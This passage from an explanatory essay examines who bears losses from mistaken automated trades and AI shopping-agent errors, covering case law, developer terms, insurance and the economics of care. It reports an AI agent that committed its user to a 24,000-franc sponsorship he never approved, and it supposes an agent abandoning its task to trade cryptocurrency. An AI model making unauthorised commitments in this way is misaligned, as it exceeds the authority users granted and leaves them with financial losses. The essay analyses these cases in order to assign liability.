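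A check on prices would not have been enough. Knight capped the price of some orders at 9.5% from the market's best quote, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. It also couldn't have detected repeated purchases at ordinary prices. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the episode.

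The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The rule matters more before anything goes wrong, because the SEC can act against a broker with poor controls even if they haven't yet caused a loss. The rule doesn't determine who bears the loss from a mistaken trade.

### Goldman Sachs's one-dollar orders

On 20 August 2013 Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. The SEC (2015) found that the firm had just introduced software to match its own potential trades with customers' orders. Goldman meant to keep these potential trades inside its own system until a customer's order matched, but a configuration error turned them into live orders, each priced at $1.

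Goldman had better defences than Knight. Its circuit breakers automatically blocked outgoing orders when the number of messages rose too fast, but an employee lifted several of the blocks. Goldman had not properly explained its circuit breaker policy to the staff responsible for them. It also used much looser price checks before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime checks would have caught thousands of the orders.

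About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, Goldman could have lost $500 million. Cancellations and price adjustments reduced the loss to about $38 million. Goldman also paid a $7 million penalty for breaking the same rule as Knight, again without admitting or denying the findings.

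Whether one of Goldman's trades stood depended on how far the $1 price was from the option's value. Selling an option worth $5 a share for $1 would fail the exchanges' price test, but if the option was worth $1.05, the trade would probably stand, as most of Knight's did.

Cancelling the trades saved Goldman roughly $460 million, which the traders on the other side would otherwise have gained. Most of that gain would have been a windfall from an obvious error, but traders who had already relied on the cancelled trades could have lost money, as in the flash crash.

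### Mizuho and the order it couldn't cancel

The staffing company J-Com first traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 8 December 2005. According to The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013), the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one J-Com share for ¥610,000 that day and instead offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. That was more shares than J-Com had issued.

Mizuho noticed within minutes and tried to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's system prevented it. The broker had now sold shares it didn't own, most of which did not exist. Euromoney's *Japan* reports that Mizuho paid ¥912,000 a share to get out of the position and lost more than ¥40 billion.

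Mizuho sued the exchange for its losses on sales completed after its instruction to cancel, arguing that the exchange was entirely to blame for them, according to The Peninsula. The exchange's *Notice regarding judgment in litigation against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013), published by Mondo Visione, puts the claim at about ¥41.5 billion. In 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion, and the exchange paid ¥13.2 billion including late-payment charges. The Tokyo High Court upheld the award in July 2013, more than seven years after the sell order.

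The award was only about a quarter of the claim, although The Japan Times (2009) reported that the District Court thought the exchange was more to blame than Mizuho. The High Court's reasoning may explain part of the gap. Its presiding judge, Shintaro Kato, held the exchange responsible for failing to suspend trading promptly. That would make the exchange liable only for the sales it should have stopped, not for every sale after Mizuho tried to cancel the order. The courts also held Mizuho partly responsible.

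The ruling left most of the loss with the firm that made the mistake and moved part of it to the firm whose faulty system let the mistake grow. A similar approach would suit some disputes over AI agents. Suppose the user in the cartridge example notices the "26" and presses a cancel button before the merchant ships, but the developer's software fails to pass on the cancellation. Even if the user approved the order carelessly, the developer would have a weak case for making them pay $180 for a return that a working button would have avoided.

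### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank made a mistaken payment, and the question was whether the recipients could keep it. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting money from Revlon and passing it to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the outstanding loan three years early.

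The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes the facts in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan and direct the principal to an internal account. They had to tick three boxes and enter the account number for each, but they ticked only the one marked "PRINCIPAL".

Three people had to approve the payment, but this gave little protection because all three misunderstood the boxes in the same way. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without showing the amount. The staff meant to send the interest, so the warning looked normal and one of them clicked "YES".

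Citibank found the mistake the next morning and asked for its money back. Managers for some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten others refused to return about $500 million. The loan was then trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because investors doubted that Revlon could repay it, so the mistaken payment gave these lenders far more than they could have got by selling their loans.

#### When a recipient can keep a mistaken payment

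New York law normally requires the recipient of a mistaken payment to return it. One exception applies if the recipient has relied on the payment so heavily that returning it would be unfair. Another, called discharge for value, protects a creditor who receives money they were owed. Suppose a customer owes a plumber $500, and the customer's bank sends it by mistake. The plumber can keep the money if they did not mislead the bank and had no notice of the error.

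New York's highest court had adopted this second exception in 1991, in *Banque Worms v BankAmerica*, partly to make wire transfers dependable. The court reasoned that a creditor who receives money it is entitled to should be able to treat the payment as final. In 2021 a federal trial judge, Jesse Furman, applied the exception to Citibank's payment and let the lenders keep the money. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman thought they could reasonably assume the payment was deliberate, since a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had never made such a mistake before.

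The Second Circuit overturned his decision in September 2022 for two reasons. The loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders were not yet entitled to the money. They also had enough warning to make a careful person ask questions:

- Revlon had to give advance notice of an early repayment, and the lenders had received none.
- The lenders believed that Revlon was deeply insolvent.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the loan for a fraction of its face value.
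- Only four days earlier, Revlon had made investors an offer designed to avoid having to repay the loan early.

The lenders argued that the test should be whether they knew, or should have known, of the mistake. The appeals court applied a stricter test, asking whether a prudent person would have inquired. Some lenders' honest and reasonable belief that the payment was real made no difference. None of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon, though a single call to Citibank would have revealed the error.

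The court recognised a problem with this test, which was that the lenders had nothing to gain by asking whether the payment was a mistake and would lose the money if it was. So the judges asked what a prudent person would have done if they stood to suffer an avoidable loss from a mistaken payment.

The trial court's decision had already led participants in the loan market to add "Revlon blocker" clauses to loan agreements, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins' account of the case, *Second Circuit determines agent's mistaken payment of principal to lenders does not...* These clauses aim to prevent lenders from keeping mistaken payments made by the bank that administers the loan.

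#### What the rule means for an agent's payments

The ordinary rule on mistaken payments would help a user whose agent paid the same $40 invoice twice, because the merchant was owed only $40. It would also help if the agent sent the money to the wrong company. It would help the user with 26 ink cartridges much less, because they would first have to undo the contract that required them to pay the merchant $1,040.

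A legal right to recover the money also helps little when the sum is small or the recipient is hard to find. Citibank spent two years in court even though it knew who had its money and half a billion dollars was at stake. Few users would sue a merchant over a duplicate $40 payment, and the owner of the Lobstar Wilde trading bot could not easily have sued a stranger on X.

| Firm and mistake | What the unwind rule allowed | Who finally bore the loss | What changed afterwards |
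|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012: software repeated 212 customer orders without stopping | The exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, and the rest stood | Knight and its shareholders, more than $460 million | Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013: about 16,000 options orders went out at $1 | Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades | Goldman, about $38 million | Goldman paid $7 million and agreed not to break the rule again |
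| Mizuho, 2005: it offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 instead of one share at ¥610,000 | The exchange's cancel function failed | Mizuho bore most of it, and the exchange paid about ¥10.7 billion plus charges | The exchange worked to improve its trading system |
| Citibank, 2020: it sent $894 million of loan principal with an interest payment | Courts first let the lenders keep about $500 million, then reversed the decision | The lenders lost their windfall, and Citibank bore the delay | Loan agreements added clauses on mistaken payments |

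### Did losing money make the firms more careful?

Knight's history gives little support to the argument that mistaken trades should stand because firms learn from paying for their errors. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, Knight left test data in a trading system after a weekend exercise. The system used the data to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. To prevent the same mistake, Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it had not considered whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

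About a decade before its 2012 failure, Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares, and officials cancelled the trades at almost no cost to the firm. That relief did not prevent the later failure. But these are only two events, years apart and involving different systems, so they can't show whether a firm takes more care after bearing a loss or after having its trades cancelled.

Goldman made its mistake only a year after Knight's near-collapse, which should also have warned Knight's competitors. Goldman had the automatic blocks that Knight lacked, but its staff switched them off. A firm that fears a large loss may install good controls, but employees under pressure may still turn them off.

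This evidence is biased toward failures. Regulators write detailed orders about firms that failed, but a broker that read about Knight, checked its servers and found an old program would not appear in one. The four mistakes therefore show that the prospect of a loss does not always make firms careful enough, not that it has no effect.

Several of the later changes came from rules and contracts. IR Impact's *New SEC testing and reporting standards expected* (2012) reported that, after Knight's failure, Schapiro had asked her staff to speed up a rule on the reliability of exchanges' systems. The Revlon blocker clauses made mistaken payments easier to recover. They didn't require banks to be more careful, and easier recovery could even make banks slightly less careful.

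A better reason for leaving the loss with Knight is that Knight controlled the software. The firm wrote the program, chose to leave the old code in place and could have installed a limit that worked. Knight was also a professional firm with capital to absorb losses. The software malfunctioned while processing customers' orders, but the surplus trades went to Knight's own account and its customers did not have to pay for them.

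Unlike Knight, a consumer who asks an AI agent for one ink cartridge cannot inspect the code, test an update or require a second engineer to check it. Losing $1,000 might teach the consumer to write clearer instructions or to stop using the agent, but it would not repair the software. The developer's role here is much closer to Knight's, and the consumer's is closer to that of Knight's customers. A firm that builds its own purchasing agent and sets its limits has a weaker claim to be treated like a consumer, because it controls many of the things Knight controlled.

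## What the developer owes, and what insurance covers

A user who sues the developer over an agent's mistake may recover little, even though the developer controls the software that misread the request. The developer's terms usually cap what it owes, and negligence and product liability law seldom cover a loss of money alone. Liability insurance doesn't cover the rest of the user's loss, because it pays only when the developer owes the user something.

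The claim may also be smaller than the user thinks, because courts expect people to limit their own losses. A user who could return the 25 spare ink cartridges can't keep them and demand $1,000. They can realistically claim only the $180 that the return costs.

### What the contract promises

When users open an account, they accept terms in which the developer rarely promises that an agent will buy the right thing. The table compares the 2025 American consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies often revise their terms, and a shopping feature can have its own.

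| Developer | Most it would owe | Cap for a free user | Cap after a year at $20 a month | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |

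For the paying user, OpenAI's and Google's liability caps would cover the $180, while Anthropic's would fall $60 short. None would come close to covering a family's $2,000 loss on flights for the wrong weekend. The user must also prove that the developer broke the contract, which is hard when the terms offer the service without a warranty. All three companies exclude indirect losses, and a developer could argue that return costs are indirect.

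Arbitration sends the dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. OpenAI's clause also stops users from joining a class action, but it lets them use a small-claims court, which would suit a $180 dispute better.

A court can refuse to enforce a term that is grossly one-sided and that the consumer had no real chance to negotiate. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers placing all responsibility on the user may be open to this challenge. A cap on liability is easier to defend than a complete disclaimer because it lets the user recover some of the loss.

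British consumers start with stronger rights. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty or cap its liability below the price of the service. EU law lets consumers demand a repair, a price reduction or cancellation when a digital service doesn't work as agreed. But a refund of a month's subscription would not cover the cost of the return, and EU law leaves compensation for other losses like this largely to each country.

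Firms can sometimes negotiate better terms. David Tilbury, the lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, recommends that financial and retail contracts say how the parties will share losses from an agent's errors. He also recommends indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and service standards that measure how the model behaves as well as whether the system is running.

A misleading advertisement may give a consumer a better claim than the contract does. Many American states let consumers sue over deceptive business practices and recover lost money, and in Massachusetts a court can double or triple the damages for a knowing violation. A developer that advertised a "guaranteed" spending limit and failed to enforce it would be vulnerable to such a claim. But a developer that openly warns users that its agent can make mistakes has probably not deceived them when it makes one.

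### Why negligence and product liability seldom cover lost money

A user might try to avoid the contract's limits by suing for negligence or a defective product. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says, according to PYMNTS, that such cases could allege a defective design, inadequate safeguards or a failure to warn users about an agent's limitations. The cartridge user could argue that the software turned "one cartridge" into a mandate with no quantity.

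American courts generally reject these claims under the economic loss rule when the person has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), tanker operators sued over turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court, applying maritime law, held that they had no claim in negligence or product liability. It reasoned that buyers can bargain for a warranty if they want protection from a product that works badly. Most states apply a similar rule, though their exceptions vary.

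That reasoning suits a shipping company much better than a consumer who can only accept the developer's terms or leave. The rule is also meant to prevent one mistake from creating claims of unpredictable size. A fault in a popular model could cost millions of people small sums, including people who have no contract with its developer.

If the agent bought an incompatible cartridge that leaked and ruined a $300 printer, the rule might not prevent a claim for the printer, because that is damage to other property. It would still normally prevent a claim for the cost of returning 25 good cartridges.

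Many states make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. Suppose an agent said that a family's flights were refundable, the family approved them for that reason, and the airline refused a refund. The family could argue that the false statement caused the loss. They would have a weaker claim if the agent had booked the wrong weekend without saying anything.

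Negligence also requires a lack of reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if AI agents still pose a risk to others when used carefully. A user could lose money even if the developer was careful. But a developer would struggle to defend an agent that paid the same bill twice, since a simple check for earlier receipts can prevent that error.

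The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software, including AI systems, a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
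- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

The directive's explanatory text says that purely financial loss should not by itself create liability under it. A user could therefore claim the cost of recovering family photos that an agent wrongly deleted, but not $180 spent returning ink, however defective the agent was.

### A duty to put the user first

Courts generally let people recover purely financial losses from someone who owed them a duty of loyalty, as a lawyer or trustee does. That duty requires acting in the client's interests and taking no secret commissions. If a developer's deal with a seller led its agent to overpay by $25, as in Riedl and Desai's example, a user to whom the developer owed this duty could claim the $25 and perhaps any commission the developer received.

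The Future of Privacy Forum describes a growing debate over whether these duties apply to shopping agents. Even if they don't, it says, a provider could break competition or consumer protection law by favouring its own goods or charging sellers to appear in the agent's results.

A discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows that a court may treat a software company as its customers' representative. The court let job applicants proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, PYMNTS reports. But that theory concerned liability to applicants under discrimination law, not loyalty to customers. A court would want evidence that a shopping agent's developer had agreed to act for the user, and developers can write terms that deny it. A duty of loyalty would not help the cartridge user anyway, whose loss came from an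 honest mistake.

### Finding fault in the interaction log

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes deciding these disputes from the agent's interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's steps and any approvals. Its main financial example, taken from a New York Times report, is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

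Under Yao's method, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the user had granted?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as making a major financial commitment, without confirmation?

Sponsoring an event is a plausible way to get into it, but Heyneman had only set a goal and had never agreed to that method or its cost. Yao compares him to a client who tells an independent contractor what to achieve and leaves the method to the contractor. The developer could be liable if it let the agent commit users to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts.

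If an agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, Yao would hold the developer liable for a defective product, whether or not the developer had been careless. An example might be an agent that was told to arrange meetings in Davos but began trading cryptocurrency.

The cartridge log would help the user greatly by showing "one cartridge" in the request and no quantity in the mandate. Yao recognises that the developer controls this evidence and might benefit from a poor record, so courts could treat missing or selective logs as evidence against the developer. The paper also cites California's AB 316, which stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by saying the system acted on its own.

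The method is more useful for finding the mistake than for obtaining compensation. *Acting with AI* does not address the economic loss rule, which could defeat a negligence claim by Heyneman even if the log clearly showed the developer's fault. Yao's proposed standard for developers also relies on confirmation steps, which the paper acknowledges users may come to approve without much thought.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

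Even where the law allows a claim, the developer may not bear all the blame for what its software does. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four cases of accidental harm involving AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company operating it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the final round, participants learned some compensation rules and saw how their percentages would affect the payments.

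About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they could no longer blame it, many moved some of that blame to people instead of the company. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), participants did not shift all of the AI's share of the blame to the company.

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. In a second split without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%. If the company had taken on the AI's share, it would have had 55%. On a $1,000 loss, a company that paid only for its own share would owe $300 instead of $550.

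The 73% figure may exaggerate the problem. A juror could reasonably divide the AI's share among everyone in proportion to their existing blame, which would also leave the company with less than the full amount. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or user received more than this proportional share and the company received less.

In a dispute over an agent's purchase, the user and the victim are usually the same person, so shifting blame to either would reduce that person's compensation. In the example, the shopper's combined share of the fault would rise from 45% to 70%. Some states refuse all compensation to a person who is at least 50% at fault, so the shopper's award there would fall from $550 to nothing.

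None of the cases involved a purchase, though, and jurors might not add the two shares together when one person fills both roles. Many real disputes would go to arbitration or small-claims court and never reach a jury.

The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI, so a victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. This would help a shopper if both the model maker and a bankrupt shopping service were at fault, but it would not restore money lost because the jury blamed the shopper.

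### When software exceeds its instructions

The New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS in November 2026 favoured a simpler rule, that AI providers should bear the loss whenever their software exceeds its instructions. This is persuasive when a user has recorded a $40 limit and the agent spends $1,040, because the developer offered the limit, wrote the software that exceeded it and holds the log.

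A developer's best reply is that few disputes are so clear. People leave out details, change their minds and give vague instructions such as "somewhere nice near the beach". A merchant's page may have misled the agent, or the user may have switched off the confirmation step. A developer that charges $20 a month could owe thousands of dollars for one bad order, so it might have to raise its prices or refuse expensive purchases.

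These are good reasons not to make the developer pay for every disappointing hotel, but they are much weaker when the agent breaches a recorded limit. They are also fairly weak for the cartridge order, because "one cartridge" is a clear instruction even though the software failed to record it.

### What insurance covers

Insurance could make a developer's promise to pay more reliable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 commercial insurance products and exclusions. Among the combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, they offered cover in just over half, excluded it in about a fifth, and were unclear in the rest. The study used public descriptions, not actual contracts, so it treats its count of covered risks as an upper limit.

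Coverage is often unclear under older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because a claim may succeed even though nobody considered the risk when setting the price. A policy for professional mistakes by technology companies might cover losses from a faulty shopping agent. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so they probably wouldn't pay for an agent's unwanted purchases.

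Insurers have started to remove this uncertainty by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, using standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

Specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Armilla's policy covers errors by AI models and agents, with limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) advertises up to $50 million in cover for developers, linked to an audit. But a liability policy usually pays only what the developer legally owes, so the insurer may pay nothing if the economic loss rule and the developer's own terms protect the developer from liability.

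Munich Re's aiSure avoids this problem by insuring a developer's guarantee to its customers that the AI will perform to a certain standard. A shopping agent's developer could promise to cover return costs whenever an order differs from the user's request. The cartridge user could then claim $180 without proving negligence, provided the promise required the order to match the original request and not only the faulty mandate.

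### Rewarding reliable agents

Suppose an agent places a million orders a year, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each mistake costs $180. The expected loss is $180,000 a year. If the insurer adds 40% for expenses, uncertainty and profit, the premium is $252,000, or about 25 cents an order. Halving the error rate could save the developer $126,000 a year in premiums, so checks that achieve this would be worth buying if they cost less than that.

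Nobody appears to have published an error rate for live purchases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using performance tests in place of missing claims data and charging less for systems with better safeguards. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for this insurance, but several co-authors work for AI developers, universities and other insurers.

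*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also proposes that insurers base premiums on how an agent behaves in use. Yao similarly suggests lower premiums for agents that keep good logs and ask for confirmation before risky steps. Logs from real use would reveal mistakes that a test missed, but the insurer would have to reassess the agent whenever the developer changed the model.

Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers understand their customers' risks. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so they don't prove the underwriters wrong, but insurers may be charging careful and careless firms similar prices.

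### Why shared errors are hard to insure

Insurance works best when only a few customers suffer a loss at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders with a 1% error rate, if each error lost $180, an insurer would pay $1,800 on average, whether the errors were independent or shared. Independent errors would rarely cost it more than $3,600, but a shared fault could cost it $180,000, and keeping that much money available makes the cover more expensive.

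Insuring agents from several developers may not spread this risk, because the developers may use the same model. Trout and colleagues report that three model makers account for more than 80% of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at a model maker until the industry can measure the risk better. A small shopping service's insurance could therefore exclude the failure most likely to affect all its users.

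Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insured firms from one model's failure. Insurers manage hurricane risk partly through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. A storm's strength can be measured, but the industry has no accepted measure for a faulty model. Outages are easy to detect but would be a poor measure, because an outage might cause no wrong purchases, and a small change in how a model reads quantities could cause thousands without any outage.

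Shopping errors should be easier to insure than some other AI failures because the agent can have a spending limit. An insurer could cap its payments at $200 per order and $1 million per fault. It would then know the most it could lose from a fault, but users might recover only part of their money if losses exceeded those caps.

### Money posted in advance

A developer could also post a bond, which guarantees money for users if the developer fails to pay them. A bond would be most useful for a small company that might close after a serious error. The bond company normally recovers what it pays from the developer, so the developer still bears the loss if it can afford to.

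*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that AI agents with no assets should stake their reputations as collateral. An agent that failed to meet an obligation would receive a lower score on a public blockchain. The score might warn future customers, but it would not pay for a loss such as the cost of returning ink the agent bought by mistake. A developer could also replace a low-scoring agent with a new one unless the system linked the score to the company behind it.

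Freight brokers, which connect businesses that need goods moved with trucking firms, offer a more practical model. American law requires each broker to have a $75,000 bond or trust fund. The same sum would cover 416 claims of $180 each against a shopping agent's developer. If a shared error affected 1,000 users at once and the developer had no other money, each would get $75.

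## How placing the loss changes the care people take

Liability rules determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and they also affect how often that happens, because people usually take more care when they expect to pay for a mistake. Economists have studied this effect since the 1960s, mostly in road accidents and dangerous products. Before then, according to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, the only economic question about accidents seemed to be how best to compensate the victims. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

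Calabresi's best-known idea is to place a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. If a merchant could block a double charge for one cent, while a user would spend $2 worth of time looking for it, the merchant should bear the loss, because it then has a reason to spend the cent. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) argued that courts can ask which side is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, without having to identify the best precaution themselves.

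Wagman suggests that the industry apply a similar test to AI agents before disputes arise. If an agent misreads a quantity, the test would place the loss on the developer, which can correct the software. But Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes one party can prevent the accident alone. A developer's tests and a user's checks may each catch only some of an agent's errors, so the cheapest arrangement could involve both.

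### When both sides can prevent errors

Suppose a bad purchase costs $100 and 2% of purchases go wrong. The developer can halve the error rate by testing its agent, at a cost of 30 cents per purchase. The user can also halve it by checking each order, which takes about a minute, worth 40 cents at $24 an hour.

| Who takes care | Cost of care per purchase | Expected loss per purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
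| Nobody | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Only the user | $0.40 | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| Only the developer | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.30 |
| Both | $0.70 | $0.50 | $1.20 |

If the user bears every loss, the developer gains nothing by testing. The user checks, because 40 cents of effort avoids $1.00 of expected losses, and the total cost is $1.40. If the developer bears every loss, it tests but the user doesn't check, and the total cost is $1.30. Placing the loss on the least-cost avoider, here the developer, therefore gives the better of these two results, but it costs 10 cents more than having both take care.

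Splitting each loss equally doesn't solve the problem, because either the user or the developer takes care and the other relies on it. If the user already checks, testing would prevent another 50 cents of expected losses, but the developer would spend 30 cents to save only its half, 25 cents. If the developer already tests, checking would likewise save the user only 25 cents and cost 40.

No other fixed split makes both testing and checking worthwhile. The developer would have to bear at least 60% of the loss for testing to be worthwhile, and the user at least 80% for checking, which adds up to 140%. Shavell shows that the same problem arises whenever two parties acting separately contribute to an accident and each pays a set share.

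### Making the developer pay unless it tested

The parties can bring their combined cost to $1.20 per purchase under a rule that makes the developer pay for every mistake unless it tested the agent, in which case the user bears the loss. A developer that skipped the tests would face at least $1.00 of expected losses per purchase, so it spends the 30 cents on testing. The user then faces an expected cost of $1.00 without checking, or 90 cents with checking (40 cents of effort and 50 cents of losses), so the user checks too.

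This is a form of negligence rule, and the economist John Brown proved in 1973 that such rules can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. A reverse version, in which the developer pays unless the user failed to check, would also reach $1.20, but somebody would have to verify what every user did instead of verifying one developer's tests.

The result depends on that verification. If a developer could satisfy the rule with a worthless certificate costing five cents, it would buy the certificate and skip the tests. The user would still check, and the total would be $1.45, more than under either of the simple rules. Honest developers could also waste money if courts often misjudged their testing, because, as Shavell explains, people who fear such errors may take more care than is worthwhile.

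Verification also has to cost less than the rule saves. Compared with making the developer pay for everything, the rule saves 10 cents per purchase, or $100,000 on a million orders. One annual audit of the developer's tests might cost less than that, but investigating each disputed order separately probably would not.

#### A small share for the user

In 1987 the law professors Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin proposed a simpler approach to consumer payment losses, which Facciolo, in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, summarises. It rests on three principles:

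- **Spreading:** the loss should go to a party that can spread it widely. A bank can add a few cents to its charges, while a household might have to find $1,000 at once.
- **Reduction:** the loss should go to those who can prevent it.
- **Imposition:** the rule should be cheap to apply, which favours rules that don't require anyone to prove fault.

Cooter and Rubin concluded that a bank should pay regardless of fault if it alone can reduce the loss. If the consumer can also reduce the loss, they recommended dividing it, with "a relatively low limit on the consumer portion".

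If the user paid the first $20 of each $100 loss and the developer paid the rest, the developer would still test. The user would not spend 40 cents on a check that saved them only 10 cents, so the total would remain $1.30. But the user would have a reason to take any equally effective precaution that cost less than 10 cents. Cooter and Rubin's approach is therefore most convincing when the user's best precautions are quick, such as glancing at the total of a large order.

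### What users know about the risk

Liability might be unnecessary if users knew how reliable each agent was. A developer that tested its agent could charge 30 cents more per purchase, and users would pay it to avoid another 50 cents of losses. Competition would then lead to both testing and checking, even if users bore every loss.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses food poisoning to explain why this may fail. If diners know how risky restaurants are on average but can't tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Similarly, users who know only the average error rate for AI agents would not pay extra for a tested one. They would check their own orders, and the total would be $1.40.

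The result is worse if users also underestimate the average. A user who believes that only one order in 200 goes wrong expects a check to save 25 cents and won't spend 40 cents on it, so nobody takes care if that user bears the losses.

| Who bears the loss | Total if users know the average risk | Total if users think one order in 200 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | $1.40 | $2.00 |
| The developer | $1.30 | $1.30 |
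| The developer, unless it tested | $1.20 | $1.30 |

Users have little basis for judging how reliable an agent is, because there is no published error rate for live purchases. This is a strong argument for making the developer bear at least some losses, since its decision to test would then not depend on what users believe about the agent's reliability.

A user can't learn much from a single bad order about whether their agent was tested. Someone who places 50 orders a year without checking them has about a 64% chance of at least one mistake with an untested agent, and about a 40% chance with a tested one. Online reviews could combine many users' experiences, but a reviewer may not know whether the agent or their own wording caused the mistake.

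Developers could compete by offering guarantees instead. A full guarantee would cost a developer $1.30 per purchase, including the testing. But as Shavell notes, people who underestimate a risk tend not to buy protection against it. The user who expects one bad order in 200 would value the guarantee at only 50 cents.

People don't necessarily choose a payment method for its protections. Gillette and Walt, in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, point out that many consumers don't know the rules on losses. A shopper who thinks the law on cheques is more generous may still use a debit card because it is quicker in a long queue. People also use shopping agents mainly for convenience, so refund terms may have little influence on which one they choose.

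### When the developer can't pay

A company has less reason to prevent losses that are larger than everything it owns. Suppose a small developer has 10,000 users who each place one order, and there is a 2% chance that a faulty update ruins every order, for a total loss of $1 million. Testing the update costs $3,000 and cuts that chance to 1%.

A developer that could pay the full $1 million would save $10,000 in expected liability by testing. But if it had only $200,000, it could not lose more than that, and testing would save it only $2,000. Because the test costs more than that, the developer would do better to skip it and risk bankruptcy.

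One remedy Shavell discusses is to make a larger company liable if it has some control over the smaller one. A model maker that could cut off careless developers might therefore have to pay for their mistakes. Another is to require a minimum level of assets, but this might exclude small developers whose agents are worth having despite the risk.

Compulsory insurance would compensate users, but it would make the developer more careful only if the insurer could check whether the developer tests the agent and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, full insurance could remove what little reason the developer had to test.

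### Moral hazard among users

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (Douglass, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2009) argues that card networks' zero-liability promises almost certainly increase fraud at least slightly. It cites a Canadian survey in which 60% of people didn't shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching, and 37% didn't shield it even when they thought someone could see it.

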